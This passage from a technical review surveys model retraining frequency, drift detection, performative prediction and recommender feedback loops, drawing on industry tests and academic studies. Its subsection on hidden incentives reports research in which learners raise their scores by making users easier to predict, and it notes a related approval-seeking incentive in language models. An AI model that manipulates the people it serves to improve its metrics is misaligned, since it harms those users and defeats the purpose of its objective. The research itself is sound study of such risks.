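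A version pretrained once, on the first 14 days, reached a click AUC of 0.7852. Refreshing the pretraining every day as well lowered the score to 0.7837. The two kinds of training were changing the same parameters in unrelated or conflicting directions, so each undid some of the other. Wang and colleagues then gave each stage its own parameters, so that the task model could use what the pretrained model had learned but not change it. Daily refreshing then raised the score to 0.7867. A model of the same total size with shared parameters reached only 0.7839, so the improvement didn't come from extra capacity.

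Rehearsing stored examples from earlier days, another common remedy, did even worse. A model that did this scored 0.7732, below the 0.7806 of a model with no pretraining or rehearsal. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of such models to overfit when they see the same example more than once. Netflix does rehearse older data in its daily homepage updates, so the value of rehearsal seems to depend on the model.

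The length of the test also affected the results. A model with frozen pretrained embeddings looked competitive over a short period but became less so over 90 days, while the version with separate parameters kept its advantage. A company that ran only a four-week replay might have concluded that it could skip the refreshes.

### Live tests

The largest published gain comes from a live test and is also the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues compared online training with batch training on one of ByteDance's ads models for seven days. The online version's AUC was between 14.0% and 18.1% higher every day. In the Criteo replay, the best gain was 0.37 points, or about 0.5% of the batch model's score.

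If the batch model in the live test had an AUC of 79, a 16% gain would mean an AUC of about 92, which is implausibly high for ad clicks. The batch model's score may have been much lower, or the percentage may refer only to the part of the AUC above 50, the score of random guessing. But the replay gain, calculated that second way, would still be only 1.3%. The batch model may have been far older than two days, or the live ads may have changed so quickly that it had learned nothing about many of them. Each model also influenced which ads its own users saw, so the two scores come from different sets of impressions.

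Liu and colleagues don't give the batch model's age, its retraining schedule or its AUC, and they report no change in clicks or revenue. The gap between the online and batch models was 14.4% on the first day and 15.2% on the last, with no steady rise in between. If a single batch model had been aging all week, the gap should have widened steadily. The batch model was probably being retrained too, or else something other than its age caused most of the difference. The test is decent evidence that online training helped this model, but the size of the gap shouldn't be used to predict gains elsewhere.

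The shopping site Taobao provides a cleaner comparison. It uses a generative model to suggest search queries on its homepage. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that switching on daily reinforcement-learning updates consistently improved the click-through rate in a ten-day live test. In a separate 30-day test, the system raised the value of goods sold by 10.7%, but that figure covers the entire new design, not just the daily updates.

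*KuaFu* (2026) describes a live test with an unusually long follow-up. The engineers refreshed their summaries of users' shopping behavior weekly instead of monthly, kept 5% of users on the old version for ten months, and measured a 1.37% increase in sales value (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.03%). But the new summaries also covered two years of behavior instead of one, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the faster refresh.

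Shopee's live test has the strongest design of the group. Wang and colleagues assigned over ten million users to each version for two weeks and compared two identically treated groups to check that the random split worked. The version with separate parameters raised sales value per user by 1.75% and advertising revenue by 1.53%. After the full rollout, they removed the new system for a week, and sales value fell by 1.21% and revenue by 1.50%, so the original gain is unlikely to have been a fluke or a brief novelty effect. But the old system had also been updated continually for more than six months, so the experiment shows the value of a better way to absorb new data and doesn't test how often to do it.

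### When fresher data pays

The gain from an update depends first on how much has changed since the last one. In LiveUpdate's experiments, an hour without updates reduced performance more than ten times as much on the Criteo dataset as on the Avazu dataset under the same procedure. Netflix likewise found large losses in predicting what a viewer wants tonight and small losses in predicting lasting taste. Frequent updates are most useful when new ads, videos or products keep arriving.

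The label delay limits the benefit further. If a system waits ten minutes for clicks before it trains, the newest data in the live model are on average 40 minutes old with hourly updates and 15 minutes old with updates every ten minutes. If it waits three days for purchases, the same change reduces the average age only from 72.5 hours to just under 72.1. LiveUpdate keeps its logs for only ten minutes, so it would miss nearly all such purchases.

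Even when labels arrive quickly, updating more than about once an hour may gain very little. Whether more frequent updates are worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the business. A company that won't accept a 0.01% loss of accuracy will pay for improvements that a smaller company could not detect in a live test.

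## Methods for detecting drift and deciding when to retrain

An advertiser's click model gets its labels within minutes, so engineers can quickly see when it becomes less accurate. A bank that screens card payments may wait weeks for customers to dispute a charge, so its fraud model can be wrong all that time before the measured error rises. Statistical tests called drift detectors raise an alarm when recent data differ from older data by more than chance would explain. Engineers can retrain when a detector raises an alarm, but it is surprisingly hard to do better this way than by retraining on a fixed schedule.

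### Three kinds of change

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard classification of drift, based on which part of the data changes. Here, x is the features of a payment and y is whether it was fraudulent.

A change in the inputs alters P(x), the mix of cases. For example, a bank signs up thousands of students and starts to see more small payments late at night. Each kind of payment is still as likely to be fraudulent as before. The model may do worse because its training data included few such payments, but what it learned is still correct.

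P(y) changes when an outcome becomes more or less common. Suppose criminals steal a batch of card numbers and the share of fraudulent payments doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, while fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before. The model still ranks payments in the right order, but its probabilities are too low. A payment it rates as 10% likely to be fraudulent now has about an 18% chance of being so.

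Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), which in fraud detection is the probability of fraud given a payment's features. Suppose thieves switch from buying electronics to buying supermarket gift cards, in amounts that ordinary shoppers spend. A gift card payment that would have been safe last month is now risky, so what the model learned about such payments is no longer true.

The bank can detect the student payments without labels by comparing this month's features with last month's. If fraudulent and honest payments still look as they did, it can also estimate the new fraud rate without labels, from the share of payments the model flags. For example, a model that flags 80% of frauds and 1% of honest payments will flag 1.079% of all payments when the fraud rate is 0.1% and 1.158% when it is 0.2%. Neither method is reliable for the gift cards, because the mix of payments may look the same as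 before. The bank would then learn of the change only from disputes that arrive weeks later.

Tests on inputs can also raise false alarms. *When to Retrain* examined a public set of 590,000 transactions and found that 190 of its 428 features had shifted between the earlier and later halves. Yet models trained on the earlier data did not consistently become less accurate. A bank that retrained in response to these shifts would have gained little.

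A compromise is to label a small sample. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes CDSeer, a detector that works this way. On one company's private data, CDSeer needed 99% fewer labels than the best earlier method of its type, and its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 57.1% higher.

Sadeghian and colleagues note that a broken data feed can look just like drift. If a software fault causes payments to be recorded in cents instead of dollars, a fraud detection model's error rate rises, even though the relation between payments and fraud has not changed. Retraining would fit the model to the faulty data.

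### Two detectors that track the error rate

João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. It tracks the model's error rate p over the n labeled examples since it started, along with s = √(p(1−p)/n), the amount by which p typically varies by chance. While nothing changes, p levels off and s shrinks. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from when p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. After a warning, the system starts saving new examples. If DDM then signals drift, the system trains a new model on those examples and restarts the count.

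Suppose the low point came after 1,000 examples, with p_min = 0.10. Then s_min is √(0.10 × 0.90/1000), or about 0.0095, which puts the warning level at 0.119 and the drift level at 0.128. If the true error rate then doubles to 20%, the running rate rises slowly because it still includes the first 1,000 examples. DDM issues its warning after about 105 more examples and signals drift after about 240. If the low point had come after 100,000 examples, the thresholds would be tighter, but DDM would need about 1,900 more examples to signal the same change because the longer record would dilute the new errors.

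ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, deals with this by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent results, recording 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct prediction. When a new label arrives, ADWIN adds the result to the window and tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the average error of the two parts differs by more than a bound ε, it drops the older part and checks again. The bound is

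ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerated risk of a false alarm. With δ = 0.002 and 500 results in each part, the error rates must differ by 17 percentage points for ADWIN to detect a change. With 5,000 in each part, a difference of about 6 points is enough. The window grows while the error rate is steady, which lets ADWIN detect smaller changes, and it shrinks after a change. Practical versions use a somewhat tighter bound.

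Both methods have trouble with gradual drift. DDM's running average rises slowly, and ADWIN may find no split where the two sides differ enough. A review of models of physical equipment, *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), notes that prediction error may rise only after the underlying data have changed, so alarms based on it can come late. According to *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), researchers also have no well-standardized way to test detectors, so published rankings are a weak guide to choosing one.

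### Schedules and alarms compared

*When to Retrain* compared the policies in simulated streams of 10,000 examples. The rule linking inputs to outcomes changed halfway through, and each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. A fixed schedule spread the retrainings evenly. An error-threshold policy retrained when the error rate over the last 200 examples passed 27%, slightly above the normal 23.8%. The last policy retrained whenever ADWIN raised an alarm. The table gives average accuracy (%) after the change for a model that stayed frozen between retrainings.

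| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| No retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The error-threshold policy often reacted to noise. When retraining was fast, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none afterward. With a slower pipeline, its accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because it couldn't start a new retraining while another was running and so had some left when the change came. ADWIN retrained too little under gradual change, using only 30% of the retrainings it was allowed. Alarms did better when the rule switched back and forth every 1,000 examples, but that advantage could have been chance.

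The cap on retrainings makes false alarms unusually harmful in this test, since a company that retrained too early could normally pay to do so again. But the simulated labels arrived immediately, which helps policies that react to errors. If the labels had arrived weeks late, the alarms would probably have done worse. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, which studied a real financial system, found that delays in labeling and deployment change which retraining strategies offer the best trade-off.

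When the model also made a small update after every example, the choice of policy stopped mattering. All three policies came within about a point of never retraining, at around 77% accuracy on the simulated data. This result comes from a simple linear model with immediate labels, but it suggests that online learners such as Google's ad model may gain little from retraining alarms. Updating after every example may not be necessary. In *Black-Mamba* (2026), a forecasting model that updated at every step had only about 0.3% lower squared error on simulated drift than one that updated selectively.

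Some alarm-based policies have done well. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes a policy that learns when to retrain from the results of its past decisions. It beat a fixed schedule that retrained equally often, even with delayed labels. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tested alarm-triggered retraining on four years of demand for district heating. The retraining cut one decision-tree model's error from 30.0% to 19.3%, but two other models got worse. Retraining did not consistently help more in years with more alarms.

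Factory staff often know about a change before any detector flags it. The system in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) checks each plant weekly and retrains if accuracy has fallen past a threshold, if staff have replaced or serviced equipment, or if enough new data have accumulated.

### What to do after an alarm

When a sudden change makes old data useless, the system has to collect new examples before it can retrain. If it retrains on too few, the new model learns noise, but while it waits for more, the outdated model stays in use. *When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes CALIPER, a test that estimates how many examples are enough without training the full model. It predicts each new reading in a time series from earlier readings taken when conditions were similar, and repeats this with increasingly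 strict definitions of "similar". If there are enough similar readings and the stricter definitions never increase the error, the data contain a regular pattern and retraining can begin. Across data from four fields, CALIPER matched or beat the best fixed waiting period. It assumes that similar conditions lead to similar results, which is more plausible for the behavior of machines than for that of shoppers.

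Retraining may also be the wrong response. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy called RAR, which retrains a model only if a detector signals drift, enough labels have arrived and measured accuracy has fallen. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions are not met, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model. It first tries each new model on live data, known as a canary release, and restores the old model if the new one does worse.

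Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that RAR would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but report that their prediction was wrong. They tested each policy on 13 data streams and scored it by its correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. When the penalty for retraining was small, policies with frequent retraining scored higher. If the penalty for one retraining was no larger than that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams. At larger penalties, RAR beat the schedule, the alarm-only policy and no retraining on four streams, though only within certain penalty ranges. Even on a stream with deliberately corrupted features, where RAR did roll back, it scored lower than policies that simply retrained.

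These scores count every error equally, so a bad model is penalized only for the extra mistakes it makes before the next one replaces it. That is reasonable for ad clicks, but it would be a poor way to judge a trial stage for a system in which one bad version could do lasting harm.

### Continuum and the cost of waiting

Another approach is to weigh the delay in using new data against the time spent on training. *Continuum* (Tian, Yu and Wang, 2018) describes a system that does this for many kinds of model. For each model, the system measures how long past updates took and fits a straight line, which predicts that an update on D examples will take αD + β seconds. Every update takes at least β seconds, however few examples it includes. The system then tries to reduce latency, the time between an example's arrival and the end of the update that includes it.

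Tian and colleagues found that even when computing power is free, retraining nonstop, with each update starting as soon as the last one ends, is not the fastest way to incorporate new data. Suppose an update takes 10 seconds plus 0.01 seconds per example, and 300 new examples arrive one second into an update on 100 others. If the system finishes the current update and then starts another, the first 100 examples wait 11 seconds and the other 300 wait 23, an average of 20 seconds. If it abandons the update and starts again with all 400, the average is only about 14 seconds. But if the 300 had arrived nine seconds into the update, finishing it first would have been faster.

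In general, when B new examples arrive δ seconds into an update on D examples, Continuum restarts the update if Bβ ≥ αDB + (D + B)δ. In live tests on Amazon's cloud, this policy reduced latency by 9.5% on average and 15.2% at best, compared with nonstop retraining. The fixed cost can also make it slow to run a separate update for every example. In the case above, 400 such updates would take more than an hour.

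Continuum has a second policy for users who pay for computing. It continually calculates the regret, which is the total waiting that one extra update at the best earlier moment would have saved. It starts an update once the regret exceeds wβ, where w is the amount of waiting the user wants each second of training to save. Tian and colleagues proved that the combined total of waiting and training is then at most about twice the lowest achievable with perfect knowledge of future arrivals. Compared with a fixed schedule, the policy used 19% less training time on average for the same latency, or cut latency by 20% for the same training time.

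The tests used stretches of data only 15 minutes long, and the gains come from responding to data that arrives unevenly. Continuum also treats every example as equally valuable, so a thousand routine clicks are as likely to trigger an update as a thousand that reveal a new trend. To judge how much staleness matters, a company would also need to know how much accuracy its model loses per hour. Ad companies have estimated this by replaying their logs.

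### How quickly models age in other fields

Long records from other fields suggest that even infrequent retraining can make a model much more accurate. *Comparative study of global pooling for pre-departure ship fuel consumption prediction* (2026) followed a model over nine quarters. Without retraining, its predictions were off by an average of 14.7%. Retraining every quarter on all past data reduced the error to 9.0%, and using only the last four quarters reduced it to 8.8%. With only the last two quarters, the error was 9.9%, so although recent data mattered most, the model still needed about a year of history.

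Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, tested retraining schedules on five years of production data from their employer, the chemicals company Merck. The data cover about 1,200 batches of one product and include a supplier's move to a new site. Retraining every five batches, or roughly every ten days, gave the best results under both sudden and gradual change. Searching for new model settings at each retraining took more computation without improving the results. The study covers only one quality measure of one product, but in that case a fixed schedule coped with a supply change that might have seemed to require a drift detector.

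Retraining cannot always restore accuracy. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four successive periods, using the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The score of a model that was not retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions scored 6.4 to 9.5% higher, but their scores also declined. Either the later frauds were harder to detect or the features no longer captured what set them apart, and retraining can't add information that the features lack.

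The right retraining interval varies widely between systems. *LAVA* (2024) describes a production model that predicts how long virtual machines in a data center will run and remains accurate for weeks after training. *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (2026) forecasts demand for computing services with models so small that the system retrains them for every prediction, using about 192 data points each. Training takes less than a second, so the system needs no drift detector. Insurers have reason to retrain less often, even when training takes little computing. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) notes that frequent changes to live models may be difficult in such a heavily regulated industry.

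### Zillow's home-buying losses

The American property website Zillow used forecasting models to help set the prices at which it bought homes, which it planned to resell within months. In November 2021 it announced it would close this business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company was closing the business because house prices had proved far less predictable than it expected.

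Writers on machine learning often cite Zillow's home buying as a case of concept drift, and the timing fits. American house prices rose very quickly in early 2021 and then more slowly, so the relation between a home's features and its resale price was changing. Zillow learned each home's resale price only months after buying it, and by then it had bought many more.

But Zillow's rival Opendoor faced the same market and stayed in the business. Zillow also chose how aggressively to bid and how many homes to buy, and those choices could have caused large losses even with a stable model. Owners are also more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so a buyer can overpay on average even if its forecasts are right on average. To separate these explanations, an outsider would need Zillow's monthly forecast errors, including those for homes whose owners rejected its offers.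 Without that data, drift plausibly explains some of the losses, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

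## Theory and simulation of feedback loops

A recommender gets data only on the items it shows, so it tends to correct its overestimates but can keep its underestimates indefinitely. Suppose 5% of viewers would click on a new video, and the system shows it to 20 people. If nobody clicks, which has a 36% chance of happening, the model rates the video as poor and stops showing it, so no new data arrive to correct the mistake. If three people click, the model overrates the video and shows it more, and the extra data soon reveal the true rate.

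Researchers have used mathematics and simulation to work out what happens when such a loop runs for many rounds.

### Police patrols as balls in an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends a police officer to one of two areas each day, with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. The officer can record crimes only in the area visited, so each day's choice can affect later ones. The process works like drawing from an urn of red and black balls, with one color for each area. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of that color.

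If both areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting records and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely in the long run. If visits uncover a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols.

Convergence can take a very long time. If each area starts with ten records, the urn's average path takes about 300 billion recorded crimes to give the second area 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, chance and the starting records would matter more than such a small difference in crime. Convergence is faster when the crime rates differ more and the system discards old data. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, each record had a 1% chance of being deleted after each round. Within 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the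 higher-crime of two areas, although it had only 56.7% of the crime.

Residents' reports provide some data from places the police don't visit. When the simulation gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. Ensign and colleagues assumed that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. In reality, reporting is uneven, so the reports would probably help less than they did in the simulation.

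### When retraining settles down

In the urn model, crime rates stay the same and only the records are distorted. Predictions can also change the outcomes themselves. If a bank rates an applicant as risky and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and sets out a general theory of them.

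Standard learning theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whereas in performative prediction they come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the parameters θ of the deployed model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on data from D(θ) gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower average loss on the resulting data. A company can check stability with its current data, but to check optimality it would have to know how people would react to models it has never deployed.

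For example, let θ be the predicted watch time of a video in minutes. The platform promotes videos with high predictions, so the average watch time is 1 + εθ, where ε is the strength of the model's influence. If the model minimizes squared error, each retraining sets the prediction to the last observed average. With ε = 0.5 and a starting prediction of 0, the next predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2, where the prediction equals the average watch time. With ε = 1.2, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they grow without limit.

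Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

In the general case, the sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity γ is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upward, and the smoothness β is a limit on how fast the loss's slope changes as the parameters or the data change. For squared error in the watch-time example, γ and β are both 2, so the influence has to be below 1.

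If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts the chance that a road will be clear. If the prediction is at least 50%, drivers fill the road, and otherwise they avoid it. An app that retrains on only the latest day will alternate between predicting 100% and 0% forever.

A stable model need not be optimal. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a confident forecast makes it more likely. The stable model predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. Its forecast is too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the forecast makes the outcome more predictable. Minimizing error on data that a model influences can therefore favor a model that changes people over one that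 describes them correctly.

### Theory from 2026

The 2020 theorem covers few commercial systems directly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the three assumptions fails. Neural networks generally violate strong convexity, though *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes that requirement. The influence of predictions on outcomes is often not smooth either. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so outcomes jump at the cutoff. A feed with ten places has a similar cutoff, since an item that slips from tenth to eleventh stops getting feedback.

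Farina and Perdomo avoid these problems by letting the company choose at random among the models it has trained over time. The models must come from a "no-regret" learning algorithm, whose average loss becomes at least as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The mixture of models is then stable however people respond. The navigation app, for instance, could retrain on all past days instead of only the latest. Its prediction would approach 50%, the road would be clear about half the time, and no fixed prediction would have done better on those days. The result guarantees stability, but the drivers might still have been better off with a different forecast.

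*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) deals with models whose influence is too strong for the 2020 theorem. Hardt adds a penalty of δθ² to the loss, which pulls predictions toward zero. In the watch-time example, each new prediction becomes (1 + εθ)/(1 + δ), and retraining converges whenever δ is greater than ε − 1. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the prediction settles at 3.33 and the actual average at 5, so the model underestimates watch time by a third. But if promotion affects all videos equally, the model still ranks them correctly, because each prediction is proportional to what Hardt calls the stable signal, the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model.

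The ranking can go wrong if promotion helps some videos more than others. Suppose two videos have stable signals of 1 and 1.2, and the influence is 1.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With the same penalty, Hardt's formula gives final predictions of 3.33 and 1.2, so the video with the weaker signal scores almost three times as high. The system converges smoothly, but its predictions favor the videos that respond most to promotion. Hardt also applies his analysis to language models trained on a mixture of real and model-generated text, and works out when the influence of the starting model fades.

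A company may also misjudge new users if it studies only those it already has. The worst case in *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) is that current users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The company's data would then make the model look accurate even though it would fail on new users.

### Simulations with fixed and changing tastes

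*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences never changed. At each step, every user picked one new item based on a nearly accurate sense of what they would like and the item's place in the list. Tenth place had about a sixth as much influence on the choice as first place. The paper compared several common recommenders with an ideal one that had access to every user's true preferences, and averaged the results over ten communities.

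The simulation measured homogenization by how much the items chosen by similar users overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly more similar than they would have been under ideal recommendations, but the effect faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step on all past data, the excess overlap kept growing and users were no better off. Users who got less value from the system tended to be more homogenized. Users' preferences were fixed, so the loop made them behave more alike only by changing what they saw.

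*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models how a user's interests change with exposure. It calls an interest degenerate if it drifts without limit from where it started. In the simplest version, each time the system shows an item, the user's interest μ changes to (1 + k)μ + b. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially with repeated exposure. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears. Whether interest becomes degenerate therefore depends on k, which describes the user. The recommender affects only how fast interest changes, by controlling how often the item appears.

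In the main simulation, a recommender showed one user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interest in an item moved in one direction if they clicked on it and in the opposite direction if they saw it but didn't click, which was enough to make every interest degenerate. All the recommenders that tried to please the user soon narrowed to the same few items. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's interests caused faster drift than systems that had to explore, and random recommendations caused the slowest drift.

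Adding a little randomness to the perfect system sped up the drift, because the system then came across items that reinforced themselves more strongly. More randomness slowed it. Steadily adding new items stopped the drift under the recommenders that explored, because no single item then appeared often enough to cause it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real interests can't be observed directly and that their model treats users and items as independent.

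A loop can also affect individuals and groups in opposite ways. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon data to simulate shoppers and periodically retrained the recommenders. Each shopper's purchases became more varied, but the shoppers' combined purchases became less varied and more concentrated on a few popular items. This can happen if shoppers all add the same bestsellers to their usual purchases. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews earlier simulations and notes that their results depend critically on modeling choices.

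The claim that recommenders push tastes to extremes depends heavily on modeling assumptions, because it requires interests that reinforce themselves. The claim that a system can develop biased estimates by learning only from what it shows depends less on such assumptions. It holds in Ensign and colleagues' model, where crime rates are fixed, and in Chaney and colleagues' model, where tastes are fixed, though the amount of harm depends on how closely people follow the recommendations.

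### Learners that gain by changing their users

A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner changes its users in this way. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a system's behavior causes in its own inputs. The system has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would raise its performance. The incentive stays hidden if the training method gives the learner no way to detect it, and changing the training method can reveal it even if the performance metric stays the same.

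In the simplest test, a learner has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary gradient training adjusts the predictions to reduce only the current error. A prediction above 0.5 increases that error, so the learner moves back toward zero and never learns to make the other number easier to predict.

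The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning settings. It trains several learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment, and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 makes its own environment easier, scores better later and gets copied. With large populations, learners often ended up making their environments easier in this way. This happened even though the measure of success was unchanged, because the selection step compared learners after their behavior had affected their data.

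An outer selection step isn't always necessary. In a second test, a learner could take a reward now at the cost of a larger one on the next step. The learner used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, set to value only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, it still gave up the immediate reward 80 to 90% of the time. Its current and previous actions were usually the same, so it wrongly credited the current action with the reward produced by the previous one.

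Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article raised a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders more than 60% accurate, those with population-based training changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it. Krueger and colleagues built these user reactions into the environment, so the experiment shows that a training method can increase such shifts, but not how large they are on real platforms.

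Companies' A/B tests could have a similar effect. If each version of a recommender keeps the same users for weeks, a version can win partly by changing those users, and the company then releases it to everyone. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this selection with context swapping, which moves the learners between environments so that the benefits of each learner's influence go to the next one. The swapping nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender. Researchers have since looked for a related incentive in language models that learn to win users' approval.

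### Exploration and inverse-propensity weighting

The usual remedy for learning only from what the system shows is to combine random exploration with inverse-propensity weighting. Random exploration gives every plausible item some chance of appearing. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for the unequal chances by giving each outcome a weight of 1 divided by the item's propensity, which is the probability that the system would show it in that situation.

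Suppose a news site fills one slot 1,000 times. It shows article A with probability 0.9 and article B with probability 0.1.

| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45 | 1.11 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Article A has more than four times as many clicks as B, but only because the site showed it more often. The weighted totals estimate how many clicks each article would have had if the site had shown that article all 1,000 times, and B's total is twice A's. A model that predicts clicks per display would not mistake A for the better article in such a simple case. Models that learn which item a user will choose next are more likely to make this mistake, because items that appeared more often dominate their training data.

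Ensign and colleagues' fix for the policing model uses the same idea. If officers go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes they find in the first area and 10% of those in the second. In simulation, the patrols then matched the true crime rates. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting made their simulated users better off and less alike.

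Weighting cannot recover anything about an item that had no chance of appearing, so it needs exploration. Rarely shown items also make the estimates noisy, because one accidental click on an article with a 0.1% chance of appearing counts as 1,000 clicks. The weights correct only for which items the system showed, so if repeated exposure has changed what people like, the corrected data will still reflect the changed tastes.

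### YouTube's correction for old recommendations

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube applied this idea to a model that selects candidate videos from a catalog of millions. The model trains by reinforcement learning on logs of what users watched. These data are off-policy, meaning that a different system produced them, because earlier versions of the model and other recommenders chose most of the videos.

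In the paper's example of the problem, ten items are worth 1 to 10 points. The old recommender picks the worst item 18% of the time and the best 2%. A new model that learns from the old recommender's logs without correction picks the best and worst items equally often, 4.5% of the time each. With the correction, it learns to pick the best item every time.

The correction weights each training example by π/β. π is the probability that the new model would choose the video, and β is the probability that the systems that produced the logs would have chosen it. YouTube couldn't record β directly because it has many recommenders, some of which involve no randomness, so it trained a second output of the same network to estimate β from the logged choices. It capped the weights at about 20 to limit noise.

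Chen and colleagues tested the parts one after another on live users. Choosing some videos at random from the model's better candidates had no measurable effect on viewing time. Adding data from this exploration, which covered 5% of users, to a model's training raised viewing time by 0.07%. The π/β correction then nearly tripled the share of nominations going to videos outside the old model's favorites. With the correction, users watched 0.53% more videos, but total viewing time did not change significantly.

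A further adjustment had a larger effect, raising viewing time by 0.85%. The basic correction pushes the model to put nearly all its probability on a single best video, although YouTube shows many at once. The engineers multiplied each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the video's chance of selection and K was set to 16. A video with a 0.1% chance gets an update almost 16 times larger, while one with a 30% chance gets almost none, so other good videos can gain probability too. The tests ran for days and measured viewing, so they show that the correction improved recommendations, but they don't show whether it prevented any change in viewers' tastes.

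When YouTube raised the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 150, viewing time fell by 0.52%, probably because the model learned too much from a few lucky clicks. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies the correction to several recommendations in a row. This increases the same risk because the weights for successive steps multiply, so three steps with a weight of 5 each give a combined weight of 125.

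## Field experiments and audits of feedback loops on live platforms

Simulations do not show whether feedback loops change what real people do or believe. Researchers outside the platforms can use volunteers, browser extensions and automated accounts to study how a ranking affects people. But they don't control what the model trains on, so they can rarely test the whole loop. Most of their experiments concern American politics, where critics have feared serious harm.

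### YouTube's recommendations and its viewers

In a 2018 New York Times essay, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people were watching. This is hard to test because someone who watches extreme videos might have found them without the recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues addressed this problem by having automated accounts replay the viewing of real people. They chose 125 users from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos.

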